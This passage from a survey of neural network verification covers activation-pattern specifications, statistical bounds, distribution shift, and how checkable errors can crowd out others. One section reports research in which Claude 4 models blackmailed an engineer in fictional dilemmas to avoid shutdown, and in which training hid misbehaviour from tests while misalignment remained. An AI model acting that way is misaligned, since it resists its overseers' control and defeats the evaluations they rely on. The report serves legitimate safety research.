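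Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, found that any two MNIST pictures of the same digit were much further apart than 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition. Boxes of that radius around the training pictures contained none of the test pictures. In one case, the training picture nearest to a new handwritten 1 was 0.53 away from it, and the network mistook an altered version of that training picture, 0.2 away, for an 8. Any box large enough to reach the new 1 would also contain the altered picture, so the robustness property would be false and even a better verifier could not prove it.

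### Specifying by neuron activation

Geng and colleagues propose defining the region by what happens inside the network. Their *neural activation pattern* for a digit lists some neurons that must be active and some that must be inactive. To build the pattern for the digit 1, they run all the training pictures of a 1 through the network and count how often each neuron is active. Given a threshold δ, a neuron must be active if it was active for at least a share δ of the pictures, and inactive if it was active for at most a share 1 − δ. The other neurons can be in either state. The region contains every input that produces the pattern, even if those inputs look very different from each other. Ordinary verifiers can handle these specifications, and they don't need to check the active and inactive cases separately for neurons whose state is fixed.

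Lowering δ adds neurons to the pattern and so shrinks the region. For the digit 1, the counts on the test pictures were:

| Threshold δ | Pictures of a 1 that fit, out of 1,135 | Pictures of other digits that fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

At δ = 1.00, the verifier Marabou found inputs in the region that the network classified as other digits. At 0.99, Marabou proved that the network classifies every input that fits the pattern as a 1. This region contains 84% of the test pictures of a 1, while the boxes contain none. The proof over the whole input space covers only the digit 1, although the paper's abstract gives the 84% as if it applied to all of MNIST. The patterns for the other digits fit between 71% and 82% of their test pictures.

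The proof establishes what the network answers, though, not whether that answer is right. Running the network once on a picture shows that it answers "1". The proof adds that every other input with the same pattern gets the same answer, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that such regions also contain "garbage" images. The evidence that the answer is correct is still statistical: 959 real 1s fit the pattern and hardly any other digits do. The counts show no other digits at this threshold, but a figure in the same paper shows a test picture labelled 7 that fits a verified pattern for 1. An attacker can also move an input out of the region with a small change that switches a single neuron in the pattern.

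The results on CIFAR-10's colour pictures were weaker. With δ = 0.9 and a radius of 0.12, Marabou proved the property for three of seven pictures, and it checked only one wrong class for each. Geng and colleagues point out that this radius is ten times larger than what was verifiable before, which makes the box 10³⁰⁷² times larger in volume. By the same arithmetic as above, the larger box may contain no more real pictures than the smaller one.

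In a follow-up, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) enlarge the regions by dropping from each activation pattern every neuron that the proof doesn't need. They illustrate the method on ACAS Xu, with a set of head-on encounters in which the advisory is a weak left turn. Boxes around three example encounters covered 4.23% of this set, and activation patterns learned from the same three examples covered 7.64% to 10.61%. A pattern learned from the whole set covered 26.36%, and dropping the unnecessary neurons raised this to 32.43%. That left about two thirds of the encounters uncovered, on a network with only five inputs. For VGG-19, a large image classifier, they could only estimate the patterns, because the available tools couldn't verify them.

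### From test pictures to new ones

Statistics can extend a result to pictures that nobody has checked, provided they come from the same source. Suppose the n test pictures are an independent random sample, and nobody used them to train or choose the network. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, the true error rate is then higher than the measured one by at most

√(ln 20 / 2n)

with 95% confidence. For 10,000 pictures this is 1.2 percentage points, and for 100 pictures it is 12.

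The formula also works for certified accuracy, because each picture either meets the standard of being correctly classified and proved robust or doesn't. The CNN-7 network described earlier had a certified accuracy of 66.04% on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures at a radius of 2/255. If the sampling conditions held, a verifier could certify at least 64.8% of new pictures from the same source, with 95% confidence. This result needs both the proofs, which cover every small change to a picture, and the statistics, which cover untested pictures.

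The sampling conditions often fail. One reason is the habit of choosing settings by looking at the test pictures. Ten thousand frames from one drive also aren't an independent sample, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. For 10,000 German traffic signs with a measured error of 3.6%, the formula would give a limit of 4.8%, but the same network's measured error on Belgian signs is 11.8%.

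More elaborate methods derive limits on a network's error from how it represents its data. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) reports limits of 2.6% on MNIST, 12.4% on CIFAR-10 and 44.6% on the harder CIFAR-100 for the best networks. These limits can be much higher than the error measured by a plain test. One type of network with a test error of 44% on CIFAR images gets a useless limit of more than 95%. But the methods also split the limit into parts, which helps locate the weakness in a network.

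Choosing among networks is also harder because networks with similar accuracy can differ widely in how many inputs can be certified. Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks on MNIST for *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. All ten classified about 99.5% of the test pictures correctly. But at a radius of 0.007, the share of 100 pictures that α,β-CROWN could certify averaged 54%, with a standard deviation of 29 points and a gap of 83 points between the best and worst networks.

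To test whether the best of the ten networks would keep its advantage on other pictures, Le and Cao split the 100 pictures into halves and compared the networks' scores on each. On MNIST, the scores on the two halves had a correlation of at least 0.97. On a task of detecting frost in NASA pictures of the surface of Mars, the correlation fell as low as 0.31. That figure is rough, since it comes from ten networks and 50 pictures per half. The networks also had ordinary training, and networks trained for certification may vary less. Still, an engineer who selects a network for its certified accuracy should measure that accuracy again on new pictures.

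### What accuracy cannot reveal about stability

A network can classify all available data correctly and still be unstable on much of it. For example, a classifier might have a single input that is 0.5 for every example of class A and 0.2 for every example of class B. A network that answers "A" for values of 0.5 and above makes no mistakes on these examples, but lowering an A's value by any amount changes the answer. A network that switches at 0.35 is just as accurate and much more stable, yet a loss that only compares answers with labels is the same for both.

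Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023), in *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, prove a general version of this. They make four main assumptions:

- The examples are independent samples from one distribution, and the two classes are at least a fixed distance apart.
- The network has n inputs (at least two), at least 2n neurons in its first hidden layer, and ReLUs or similar functions.
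- Its last step is a threshold that turns the result into 0 or 1.
- The loss compares only this final answer with the label.

Under these assumptions, there are infinitely many distributions for which some network classifies all the training and test data correctly but is unstable on nearly half of it. With 10,000 examples, the network is almost certain to be unstable on at least 4,000. The proof places these examples at the corners of a cube whose surface is the boundary between the two answers. From the corner of a square, only a quarter of all directions lead into the square. With n inputs, the fraction is 1 in 2ⁿ, so when n is large, almost any small random change alters the answer. A stable network with the same architecture and the same perfect accuracy also exists, and its weights can be arbitrarily close to those of the unstable network.

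The theorem shows that such networks exist, but not that training would produce them. Bastounis and colleagues constructed the distributions specifically for the theorem, and the usual losses reward a clear margin between the classes, which the loss in the theorem ignores. This part of the result also supports verification, because a verifier that checked the neighbourhood of each example would find the instability and a test of accuracy could not.

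The theorem also shows that, for some distributions, a network is unstable at each new example with a small probability p, so the chance that it is stable at all M available examples is (1 − p)^M. A verifier could then certify every known example and the network could still fail on the next. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that there is "no guarantee whatsoever" that the certificate holds for future samples, and that reducing the risk would take datasets that grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

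Testing a sample of inputs can show that a system's failure rate is low, but it can't give certainty about every future example. If 10,000 independent examples all pass, the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, however many possible inputs there are. The shortage of data becomes serious when even one failure in a million is too many.

### Encoding physical changes

The statistical guarantees no longer apply once the source of the inputs changes. One response is to write the expected change into the specification. MetaRoom, another of the competition's benchmarks, does this for a robot's camera that moves slightly while the robot identifies objects in a room. Its designers used a dense three-dimensional scan to calculate the picture from every camera position within a small range, then recorded the lowest and highest value of each pixel. The verifier checks every picture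 within those limits.

The ranges in MetaRoom are tiny. Ladner and colleagues give examples of 0.00001 metres for a movement and 0.00025 degrees for a rotation. If each proof covered those amounts in both directions, it would take 500 proofs to cover one centimetre of movement, and a million to cover every combination of position and angle within one centimetre and one degree.

The encoding probably explains part of this. A movement along one axis is a single number, but the specification turns it into separate limits on 5,376 pixel values. If the edge of a table crosses a pixel during the movement, that pixel can have the colour of the table or of the wall behind it. The limits allow each such pixel to change independently, so they include images that no camera could take. Larger movements produce more of these images.

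The distribution-shift benchmark avoids this by using a generative model, much like the image generators in the closed-loop proofs. Its networks take a picture of a digit and a few numbers that describe a shear, a distortion that slants the digit sideways. The generative part produces the slanted picture, and a classifier then labels it. The verifier varies only these numbers, within a ball around their typical values for that picture, so the proof doesn't have to cover unrelated changes to single pixels.

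The proof then depends on the generative model. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that presents a method of this kind, acknowledges that the specification is only as good as the model's match to real changes. Each proof also starts from one known picture, so a proof that covers slanted versions of one handwritten 4 does not cover a 4 in someone else's handwriting.

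### Certified networks under changed conditions

Mao and colleagues used MNIST-C, a version of MNIST with 15 kinds of alteration, including fog, blur and noise, to test networks trained for certification. None of these alterations appeared in the training data. The researchers divided each network's accuracy on the altered pictures by its accuracy on the originals, and compared the ratios with those of ordinarily trained networks.

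Certified training had a large effect, but whether it helped or hurt depended on how the images were altered. It helped with many alterations, including one that reduces a digit to its outlines. It failed on changes in brightness, as did adversarial training. The networks with the highest certified accuracy didn't reliably perform best on altered images, and the radius used in training rarely mattered much. An engineer therefore can't use certified accuracy to choose a network for foggy conditions.

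Mao and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, but dividing accuracy on altered pictures by original accuracy makes certified networks look better there because they start with lower accuracy. At a radius of 8/255, their MTL-IBP network classifies 54% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 91% for an ordinary network. Even if the MTL-IBP network lost no accuracy on altered pictures, an ordinary network would match it by keeping 60% of its original accuracy.

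An older study is more encouraging about robustness itself. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained networks on pictures from several domains and tested them on an unseen domain. Certified robustness carried over to the new domain, and how well it carried over was not clearly related to how closely the new pictures resembled the training pictures. Training on several domains may have helped, so the result may not hold for the many developers who have data from only one.

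In theory, a proof can limit the damage from a change in conditions. Suppose that moving an input by a distance d changes the loss by at most K·d, and that the new conditions move inputs by an average distance w without changing their correct labels. The average loss can then rise by at most

K·w.

With K = 2 and w = 0.01, for example, it rises by at most 0.02. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that this reasoning needs both a limit on the network's sensitivity and an assumption about the labels. Without them, an arbitrarily small shift can take the error from 0 to 100%. A verifier can help establish K, but it would have to do so everywhere the inputs might move, and local robustness around known examples isn't enough. Both w and the labels depend on the world, so engineers have to estimate them from data.

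### Specifications that carried over to new data

Global specifications such as monotonicity, which Boetius and Leue recommend, cover every input but don't determine the right answer for any of them. The network-intrusion study by Flood and colleagues uses specifications that cover large regions of the input space, rather than all of it, and define the right answer within them. This is possible because experts know something about how attacks work.

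In a denial-of-service attack, one machine floods a server with requests, so connections between the same two machines follow each other unusually fast. The team wrote rules about features such as this timing, with limits within which the network's answer must not change, and left other features for the network to learn. The rules apply to any traffic that fits them, whichever dataset it comes from.

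Training on these rules, unlike training for local robustness, greatly improved the F1 score on a different dataset, as described earlier. It also raised the score from 0.56 to 0.95 on traffic that the team generated with different network speeds and page sizes. A more complex published detector scored about 0.54 on both datasets. The rules also helped networks detect kinds of attack they had not been trained on. A network trained only on denial-of-service attacks improved from 0.45 to 0.89 at detecting attempts to guess passwords for remote logins, which also involve rapid connections.

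The network improved because it was trained on extra examples generated from the rules, which encoded the experts' knowledge. The proof confirmed that the network had learned to follow the rules, but the study gives no reason to think that proving a less informative property would have had the same effect. Experts can rarely write rules of this kind for images.

Flood and colleagues also measured how much real traffic their specifications covered, which few verification studies do. For denial-of-service attacks, the verified specifications covered 66% of the malicious connections in the training data and 83% in the test data. For harmless traffic, they covered only 7% and 2%. The proofs cover most of these attacks but provide almost no assurance against false alarms.

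An attacker can also choose to leave the covered region. In a separate experiment, Flood and colleagues used a verifier to look for ways to evade a network that detects attacks on databases and had not been trained on any rules. Delaying packets was by far the most effective method, while changing only the packets' control flags never worked. A rule that identifies attacks by their speed doesn't apply to an attacker who slows down.

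## How checkable errors can crowd out other design errors

A verifier won't report that a rule about fast attacks misses slow ones, so a person has to notice the gap. If verification makes people less likely to look for such gaps, a system could become less safe even though every proof about it is correct.

A design error is *checkable* if it violates a written specification that the available tools can decide. ACAS Xu's short warning range, for example, became checkable only once researchers specified collisions for the whole system and built a search for them.

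### The warning in the ARCHES report

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) assess 29 directions of technical research by how they might help prevent AI from causing human extinction. They support the third, formal verification for machine learning, and point out that no one would want to find out by experiment whether a powerful system will overthrow human society.

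Critch and Krueger consider possible side effects of each research direction they discuss. For formal verification, they raise the concern that developers who have too many automated checks at hand while designing a system can "fix just the automatically verifiable issues" and leave others that they have overlooked. They compare this to overfitting. A classifier's score on its own training data is too optimistic, so researchers keep separate test data. Similarly, a system that passes the checks its developers worked with may still do badly in the world. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

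Critch and Krueger's argument is mainly about losing independent evidence. If careful developers make fewer errors of every kind, the number of checkable errors in a finished design helps indicate how many uncheckable ones it contains. Once all developers run the checker and fix whatever it finds, every design has zero checkable errors, so the count no longer helps distinguish between them. Critch and Krueger support this with analogies instead of data, and they present the side effects as possibilities, not forecasts.

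### Three mechanisms and an example

The concern combines three mechanisms that need different evidence and different remedies:

- *Selection*: tools remove the checkable errors, so most of the errors that remain are uncheckable.
- *Crowding out*: people put effort into checkable errors that they would otherwise have put into uncheckable ones.
- *Over-optimisation*: designing or training a system to pass the check creates errors that it would not otherwise have had.

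An invented example shows how much the outcome depends on which mechanism is at work. A design contains 100 errors, 60 of them checkable. Without a checker, reviewers catch half of each kind, which leaves 30 checkable and 20 uncheckable errors. A checker that catches 95% of the checkable errors leaves only 3 of them. Each checkable error does 1 unit of harm, and each uncheckable error does 5.

| Situation | Checkable errors left | Uncheckable errors left | Total | Harm |
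| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review alone | 30 | 20 | 50 | 130 |
| Checker, and review still catches 50% of the rest | 3 | 20 | 23 | 103 |
| Checker, but review catches only 20% of the rest | 3 | 32 | 35 | 163 |

The second row shows the effect of selection alone. The share of remaining errors that are uncheckable rises from 40% to 87%, but the design is safer than before. Selection does no harm unless someone assumes the checker's result applies to the whole design.

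The third row shows the effect of crowding out. A manager who counts errors would see an improvement from 50 to 35, even though harm has risen by a quarter. With these numbers, the checker increases total harm if reviewers catch fewer than 36.5% of the uncheckable errors. The result also depends on the assumed difference in harm: if an uncheckable error did only twice as much harm as a checkable one, total harm in the third row would be 67, which is lower than the 70 for review alone.

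Over-optimisation would add new uncheckable errors to the original 40. If reviewers kept catching half of them, each new error would add 2.5 to the expected harm, and 11 of them would cancel the checker's benefit.

### What remains after a proof

Selection is easiest to see in ordinary software, where developers have built whole systems with machine-checked proofs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for bugs in three of them, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several machines and uses a protocol to keep the copies consistent when machines crash or messages arrive late. Such protocols are hard to implement correctly. The team read the code, tested it with artificial network and disk faults, and checked whether bugs found in one system also occurred in the others.

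They found 16 bugs. After more than eight months, none of them was in a verified protocol:

- Eleven were in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Nine of these made servers crash or hang.
- Two were in specifications or test conditions.
- Three were in the tools around the verifier.

Most of the bugs came from wrong assumptions about things outside the proof. Verdi's developers, for example, assumed that a server reading from the network would always receive a whole request at once. When only part of a request arrived, the server crashed. One of IronFleet's tools misparsed the verifier's output after a crash and reported every program as verified, including programs with false assertions.

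The team also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, 230 were in storage on single machines, and 160 were in management tools. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing these totals with the 16, because the verified systems were research prototypes with far fewer features. A perfect proof of the protocols would have prevented about 2% of the reported bugs, though perhaps some of the worst, so the checkable share can be far below the 60% in the invented example.

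The study is good evidence of selection, meaning that bugs survive where the proofs stop, but it can't show crowding out. Nobody built the same three systems without proofs, so we can't tell whether the unverified code would have received more care in that case. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components, and the team found no shim-layer bugs in it, as one would expect from selection alone.

Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* describes a similar gap in other implementations of Raft, the protocol that Verdi uses. Raft has a formal specification, but working code is only as sound as its programmers' assumptions. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it also writes that implementing such a protocol without a formal specification would lead to vastly more bugs.

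Language models provide a case that involves tests instead of proofs. Anthropic's researchers had found that Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) generated tens of thousands of dilemmas resembling the tests and kept about 10,000 responses in which the model declined to misbehave. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these responses cut its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons cut it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data cut it to about 1%.

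Separate automated audits for a wider range of misbehaviour showed no such improvement. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it stops the test from detecting misalignment but leaves much of it in place. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, both released models, received some of this training. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

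This is close to the overfitting that Critch and Krueger described. The training removed the errors the test could detect, and a good score was then little evidence about the others. The result doesn't show over-optimisation in the sense used here, because Kutasov and colleagues don't report that the training made the model worse elsewhere. The comparison with formal verification is also loose, because these tests sample only a few kinds of situation, and a model can do well on them without learning a general rule.

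### Where attention goes

The standard account of why effort moves towards measured work comes from economics. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while critics expect teachers to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

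In the simplest version of the model, a worker divides attention between an unmeasured task, t₁, and a measured one, t₂. The worker receives a fixed wage plus a bonus that grows with measured performance, and bears a cost C(t₁ + t₂) that depends only on total attention. Attention to t₁ adds to that cost but brings no extra pay, so if there is any bonus, however small, the worker gives t₁ no attention. Without a bonus, the worker is still willing to do some work and will divide it as the employer asks. If the job is worthless when nobody attends to t₁, the employer does best to pay only a fixed wage.

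The result is less extreme when the two tasks are not interchangeable. A sound verifier comes close to measuring its own task perfectly, and for a perfect measure the model gives the best bonus rate as

α = B_c − B_u × C_cu / C_uu.

B_c and B_u are the values of a little more effort on checkable and uncheckable errors, respectively. C_uu is how fast the cost of extra effort on uncheckable errors rises as that effort grows, and C_cu is how fast the same cost rises as effort on checkable errors grows. Suppose B_c = 1, B_u = 5 and C_uu = 1. The best rate is 1 if the tasks don't interfere (C_cu = 0). It falls to zero if they conflict mildly (C_cu = 0.2) and rises to 2 if work on one makes the other easier (C_cu = −0.2).

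Applied to verification, the model predicts that crowding out depends on rewards. Engineers may neglect other errors when promotion, certification, publication or a deadline depends on passing the check and nobody can tell how thoroughly they looked for those errors. Merely having a checker available gives them no reason to do so. The model also omits the fact that a checker does much of the checkable work itself, which favours verification.

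Holmstrom and Milgrom support their theory with evidence about contracts. In the electronics industry, for instance, companies tended to employ their own salespeople rather than independent ones on commission when individual sales were hard to measure. This fits the theory, but it does not show that engineers who use verifiers overlook other errors.

In neural network verification, work on ACAS Xu was long limited to single networks, and local robustness still dominates the annual competition. Both patterns look like crowding out, but a simpler explanation is that researchers usually start with problems their tools can solve. To show crowding out, one would need to know what the same researchers would otherwise have worked on.

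None of the studies described in this section measured crowding out. Fonseca and colleagues recorded where bugs were, not how developers had spent their time, and the experiments on networks involved no reviewers. The fall from 50% to 20% and the fivefold difference in harm in the invented example are therefore assumptions. Of the three mechanisms, crowding out has the weakest direct support here, although it is the one that could make a good tool harmful without anyone making a technical mistake.

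### When training for the check creates errors

Over-optimisation is easier to test, because researchers can train networks with and without a given target and compare them. Local robustness is a natural target to test this way, because it requires a network to keep its answer and never requires it to change that answer, even when the picture changes to show something else. A network could therefore satisfy it by ignoring details that matter.

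In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues looked for this error in networks that read handwritten digits. For each of 100 test pictures, a program found a similar training picture of a different digit, shifted or rotated it slightly to match, and changed the test picture to look more like it, up to a fixed limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 pictures by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and original digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

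At a radius of 0.4, the program's changes led people to label 37% of the pictures differently, and the hand-made changes did so for 88%. The team tested another research group's network, which had a certified accuracy of 87% at that radius, on these pictures. On the 100 automatically altered pictures, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-made pictures, its answers matched people's labels 12% of the time, about as often as guessing among ten digits would.

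The proof correctly showed that the network gave the same answer throughout the region, as the specification required, even where a 3 had turned into a 5. Part of the problem was the radius, ε. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns picture x into a recognisable picture of something else. If ε is larger than ε*(x), the specification requires a wrong answer for some changed pictures, and a network that classifies them correctly fails the check. At a radius of 0.5, every picture could turn into the same uniform grey, so the specification would require different answers for identical pictures.

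A smaller radius doesn't fully solve the problem. The team trained a series of networks to resist attacks at radii from 0 to 0.4, and the larger the radius, the less often the networks agreed with people about the altered digits. Even networks trained with radii below 0.1 did worse than an ordinary one. Training at 0.2 also made networks ignore meaningful changes of 0.3 and more. This is striking because the intended resistance to attacks doesn't extend far past the training radius, and a network trained at 0.3 has very little resistance at 0.4.

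Tramèr and colleagues trace this to features that predict the right label in the dataset without defining it. For example, an 8 tends to contain more bright pixels than other digits, and small changes to each pixel barely affect that count. A network that relies on this count can be accurate and very robust on ordinary test pictures, yet still miss a few strokes that turn an 8 into a 3. A better distance measure would help, but they prove that constructing one that always matches human judgement is as hard as solving the classification task.

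Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) later confirmed the basic result in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. They trained a digit classifier to resist attacks at a radius of 0.3. Its accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 88.9%, but its agreement with people on the hand-made pictures from the earlier study fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 99.9% to 96.2%, so the usual test would hardly have revealed the drop in agreement.

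Digits are an unusually simple case, and Tramèr and colleagues chose them because no other image task had networks with strong robustness at the time. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network on the colour pictures of CIFAR-10 that withstood attacks on 74% of the test pictures at a radius of 8/255 (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*). From a small study with human participants, they estimated that about 10% of the attacked pictures no longer fitted their original label. To get a perfect score, a network would have to give those pictures labels that people reject. The 10% figure may be specific to attacks on robust networks, which tend to produce pictures that fool people too.

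*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) extends the comparison to ImageNet. Several kinds of image classifiers stay equally confident along paths between pictures that people would consider completely different, and networks trained to resist attacks tend to ignore changes far larger than those in their training. Together these studies make a good case that training for robustness can create a new kind of error. Most of the networks were adversarially trained but not certified, however, so the evidence about certified networks comes mainly from one digit classifier. Certified training also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, and ordinary tests reveal that drop in accuracy but not the new kind of error.

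A check can also lose its value when testers optimise for it. *Neuron coverage* is the share of a network's neurons that a set of tests activates above a chosen threshold. It is modelled on code coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run. Early studies found some signs that tests with higher neuron coverage exposed more errors, and tools began to generate tests that increased neuron coverage.

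Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, examined what happens when coverage becomes the goal. They took two standard attack algorithms and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. With different settings, they produced 2,095 sets of tests, containing over 200,000 pictures, for eight networks that classified images or steered a car. They then calculated how coverage correlated with three qualities of a good set of tests:

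| Quality | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation | Results in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposes errors | 2 | 33 | 64 |
| Contains realistic pictures | 1 | 44 | 64 |
| Leads to a balanced mix of answers | 3 | 21 | 64 |

The "errors" here are successful attacks, which are only one kind of fault. Some loss was also to be expected, because an algorithm that pursues coverage as well as wrong answers will usually find fewer wrong answers. Harel-Canada and colleagues claim a lack of correlation, not that coverage causes bad tests. They warn against using coverage as the objective but don't call it useless. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) cites another study in which a coverage-driven method was less effective than a gradient-based one.

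Coverage was always weak evidence of quality, so optimising for it easily made it a worse measure. A requirement to prove that an aircraft controller always turns away from a collision is much harder to satisfy in a harmful way, because that property is close to what people want. Over-optimisation is therefore a greater danger for stand-ins such as coverage and local robustness than for properties that describe safe behaviour directly.

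### How verification can expose other errors

Verification can also help reviewers catch more uncheckable errors, if a checker saves them the time they would have spent looking for checkable ones. Suppose they then catch 70% of the uncheckable errors in the invented example instead of 50%. Only 12 remain, and the harm falls to 3 + 5 × 12 = 63, less than half of what it was without the checker.

Fonseca and colleagues explain that a proof can save testers work because a verified component can violate its specification only if the developers make a mistake in the code and a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier that hides it. Testers can therefore concentrate on the boundary between verified and unverified code. All the bugs in the three systems were in parts of this boundary that typically had a few hundred lines. The team built a set of tests, called PK, that does not test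 the verified code but still detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

Whether this leaves more time overall depends on how much work the proofs take. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) notes considerable disagreement about whether machine-checked proofs are practical outside a few expensive, life-critical projects. A local robustness check that runs overnight takes almost no time from reviewers, but a proof that occupies a team's best engineers for a year may well take more time than it saves.

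Writing the specification can also expose errors before anybody runs a verifier. An engineer who has to state how fast the wind may change, or how far away an intruder counts as distant, may discover that nobody has decided. Critch and Krueger make this point in favour of formal methods, noting that explicit arguments let people identify the assumptions on which safety depends. The attempt to prove that ACAS Xu prevents collisions showed that failed proofs can be just as useful.

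These benefits come mostly from specifying a whole system and thinking hard about it. Running a script that generates a thousand robustness properties from a dataset doesn't reveal hidden assumptions about the task, because nobody has to think about the task to run it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, careful specification makes it easier to work on uncheckable errors (C_cu is negative), so it should be rewarded more. Trying to raise the number of proved properties takes effort away from that work.

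### Practices that counter the effect

Critch and Krueger suggest that anyone who develops a useful safety check should consider keeping its details private. When the stakes are very high, they want some criteria to be hidden from the designers and used only in the final decision about deployment. Kutasov and colleagues' audits worked much like this, since they exposed a weakness that the original test no longer could. But a hidden check becomes less useful each time developers learn that a system has failed it and try again, because they learn something about what it contains. Hidden specifications can also reveal only that a design fits the published checks too closely, and can't detect an error that nobody has specified.

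To catch errors outside the specification, organisations have to protect reviewers' time and independence. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, it is better to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. One engineer could be responsible for proofs and be rewarded for results, while a second looks for these other errors and receives a fixed salary. Neither then has to divide time between the two kinds of work, but a manager can still cut the second job when money is short. A safety case can make such a cut visible by listing the claims that rest on expert review.

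Engineers can also test the specification by breaking the system on purpose. Fonseca and colleagues did this to IronFleet, whose specification didn't require that a server carry out each request only once. They changed seven lines to switch off the code that removes duplicate requests, and the program still passed verification. They then wrote a tool that disables pieces of code at random and reports which damaged versions still pass. On average, it found this gap after 18 attempts on one function and after more than 8,000 on another. They recommend that such tests be designed by people who did not write the specification.

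The same idea works for neural networks. An engineer could build a collision-avoidance network that never gives the "clear of conflict" advisory, or one that always advises a left turn, and check it against the full set of specifications. If a plainly bad network passes, the set is missing a requirement.

When training against one kind of error creates the opposite kind, the training data can include examples of both. Rauter and colleagues trained a digit classifier on ordinary attacks together with 500 pictures whose meaning had changed. Agreement with people was 71.0%, compared with 57.9% after training on attacks alone, but accuracy under attack was lower, at 79.0% rather than 88.9%. Ten people had to label the 500 pictures. Results were much worse with labels from the program that made the pictures, because it was often wrong about whether the digit had changed. Tramèr and colleagues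 got some improvement by shifting and rotating the training pictures, but networks trained at large radii still did worse than ordinary ones.

An organisation can measure whether checkable errors are crowding out others. It could plant errors that the verifier can't catch in a set of designs, such as a missing requirement or a wrong assumption about a sensor, and randomly assign reviewers to work with or without the verifier's report of successful proofs. If reviewers who see the report find as many planted errors as the others, the report isn't distracting them. If they find far fewer, the organisation could have reviewers finish their own review before seeing the verifier's results.

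## Proposals to verify advanced AI systems

The AI systems that cause the most concern today write text, use computers and give advice. Researchers can verify only a very small part of systems that process language. More ambitious proposals would model a system's surroundings mathematically, or have AI write software together with a proof that the software is correct.

### What a proof about sentences covers

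Nearly a third of the questions in the 2026 competition involve sentence classifiers from a benchmark called safeNLP. According to Ladner and colleagues, one of its two classifiers deals with people asking a chatbot whether it is human, because recent EU legislation requires chatbots to disclose that they are not. The other deals with medical chatbots, which might give harmful advice. The designers suggest using such classifiers to screen messages before they reach a larger system.

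Suppose the original sentence is "Are you a robot?" The designers turned each sentence into a specification in three steps:

1. They generated rewordings that should keep the meaning. They altered individual characters and words, and had a language model, Vicuna, rephrase whole sentences.
2. They used another language model, Sentence-BERT, to turn every version into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each sentence became a point in a space with 30 dimensions.
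3. They drew the smallest box that contained all these points.

The verifier then has to prove that the classifier assigns every point in the box to the same class as the original sentence. The classifiers are so small that α,β-CROWN decided every question within the 20-second limit.

The proof covers only the path from the embedding to the class, so Sentence-BERT, which does most of the interpreting, remains unverified. A rewording that nobody generated may also fall outside the box. By the counting argument used for the satellite's histograms, if the 30 numbers varied independently, a box drawn around 100 random rewordings would miss the next one up to about 45% of the time. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the numbers in real embeddings aren't independent and users don't phrase questions the way Vicuna does.

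The box can also contain sentences with a different meaning. If it contained "Are you a doctor?", the proof would guarantee that the classifier misclassifies that question. *NLP Verification* (2024), which sets out the method behind the benchmark, attributes such problems to the embedding gap. It proposes closing the gap where possible and measuring its effects either way.

A more complete proof would include Sentence-BERT, but that is a transformer, and far smaller transformers are already hard to verify. Even a proof that the system always recognises the question would not show that the chatbot answers it truthfully.

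### Proofs through a network's mechanisms

A large network might be easier to verify if people knew how it worked. In *mechanistic interpretability*, researchers divide a network into parts and try to work out what each contributes. They look for a *circuit*, a small part of the network that accounts for a particular behaviour. To test a candidate, they usually hold everything outside it constant, run a sample of inputs and check that the output stays about the same.

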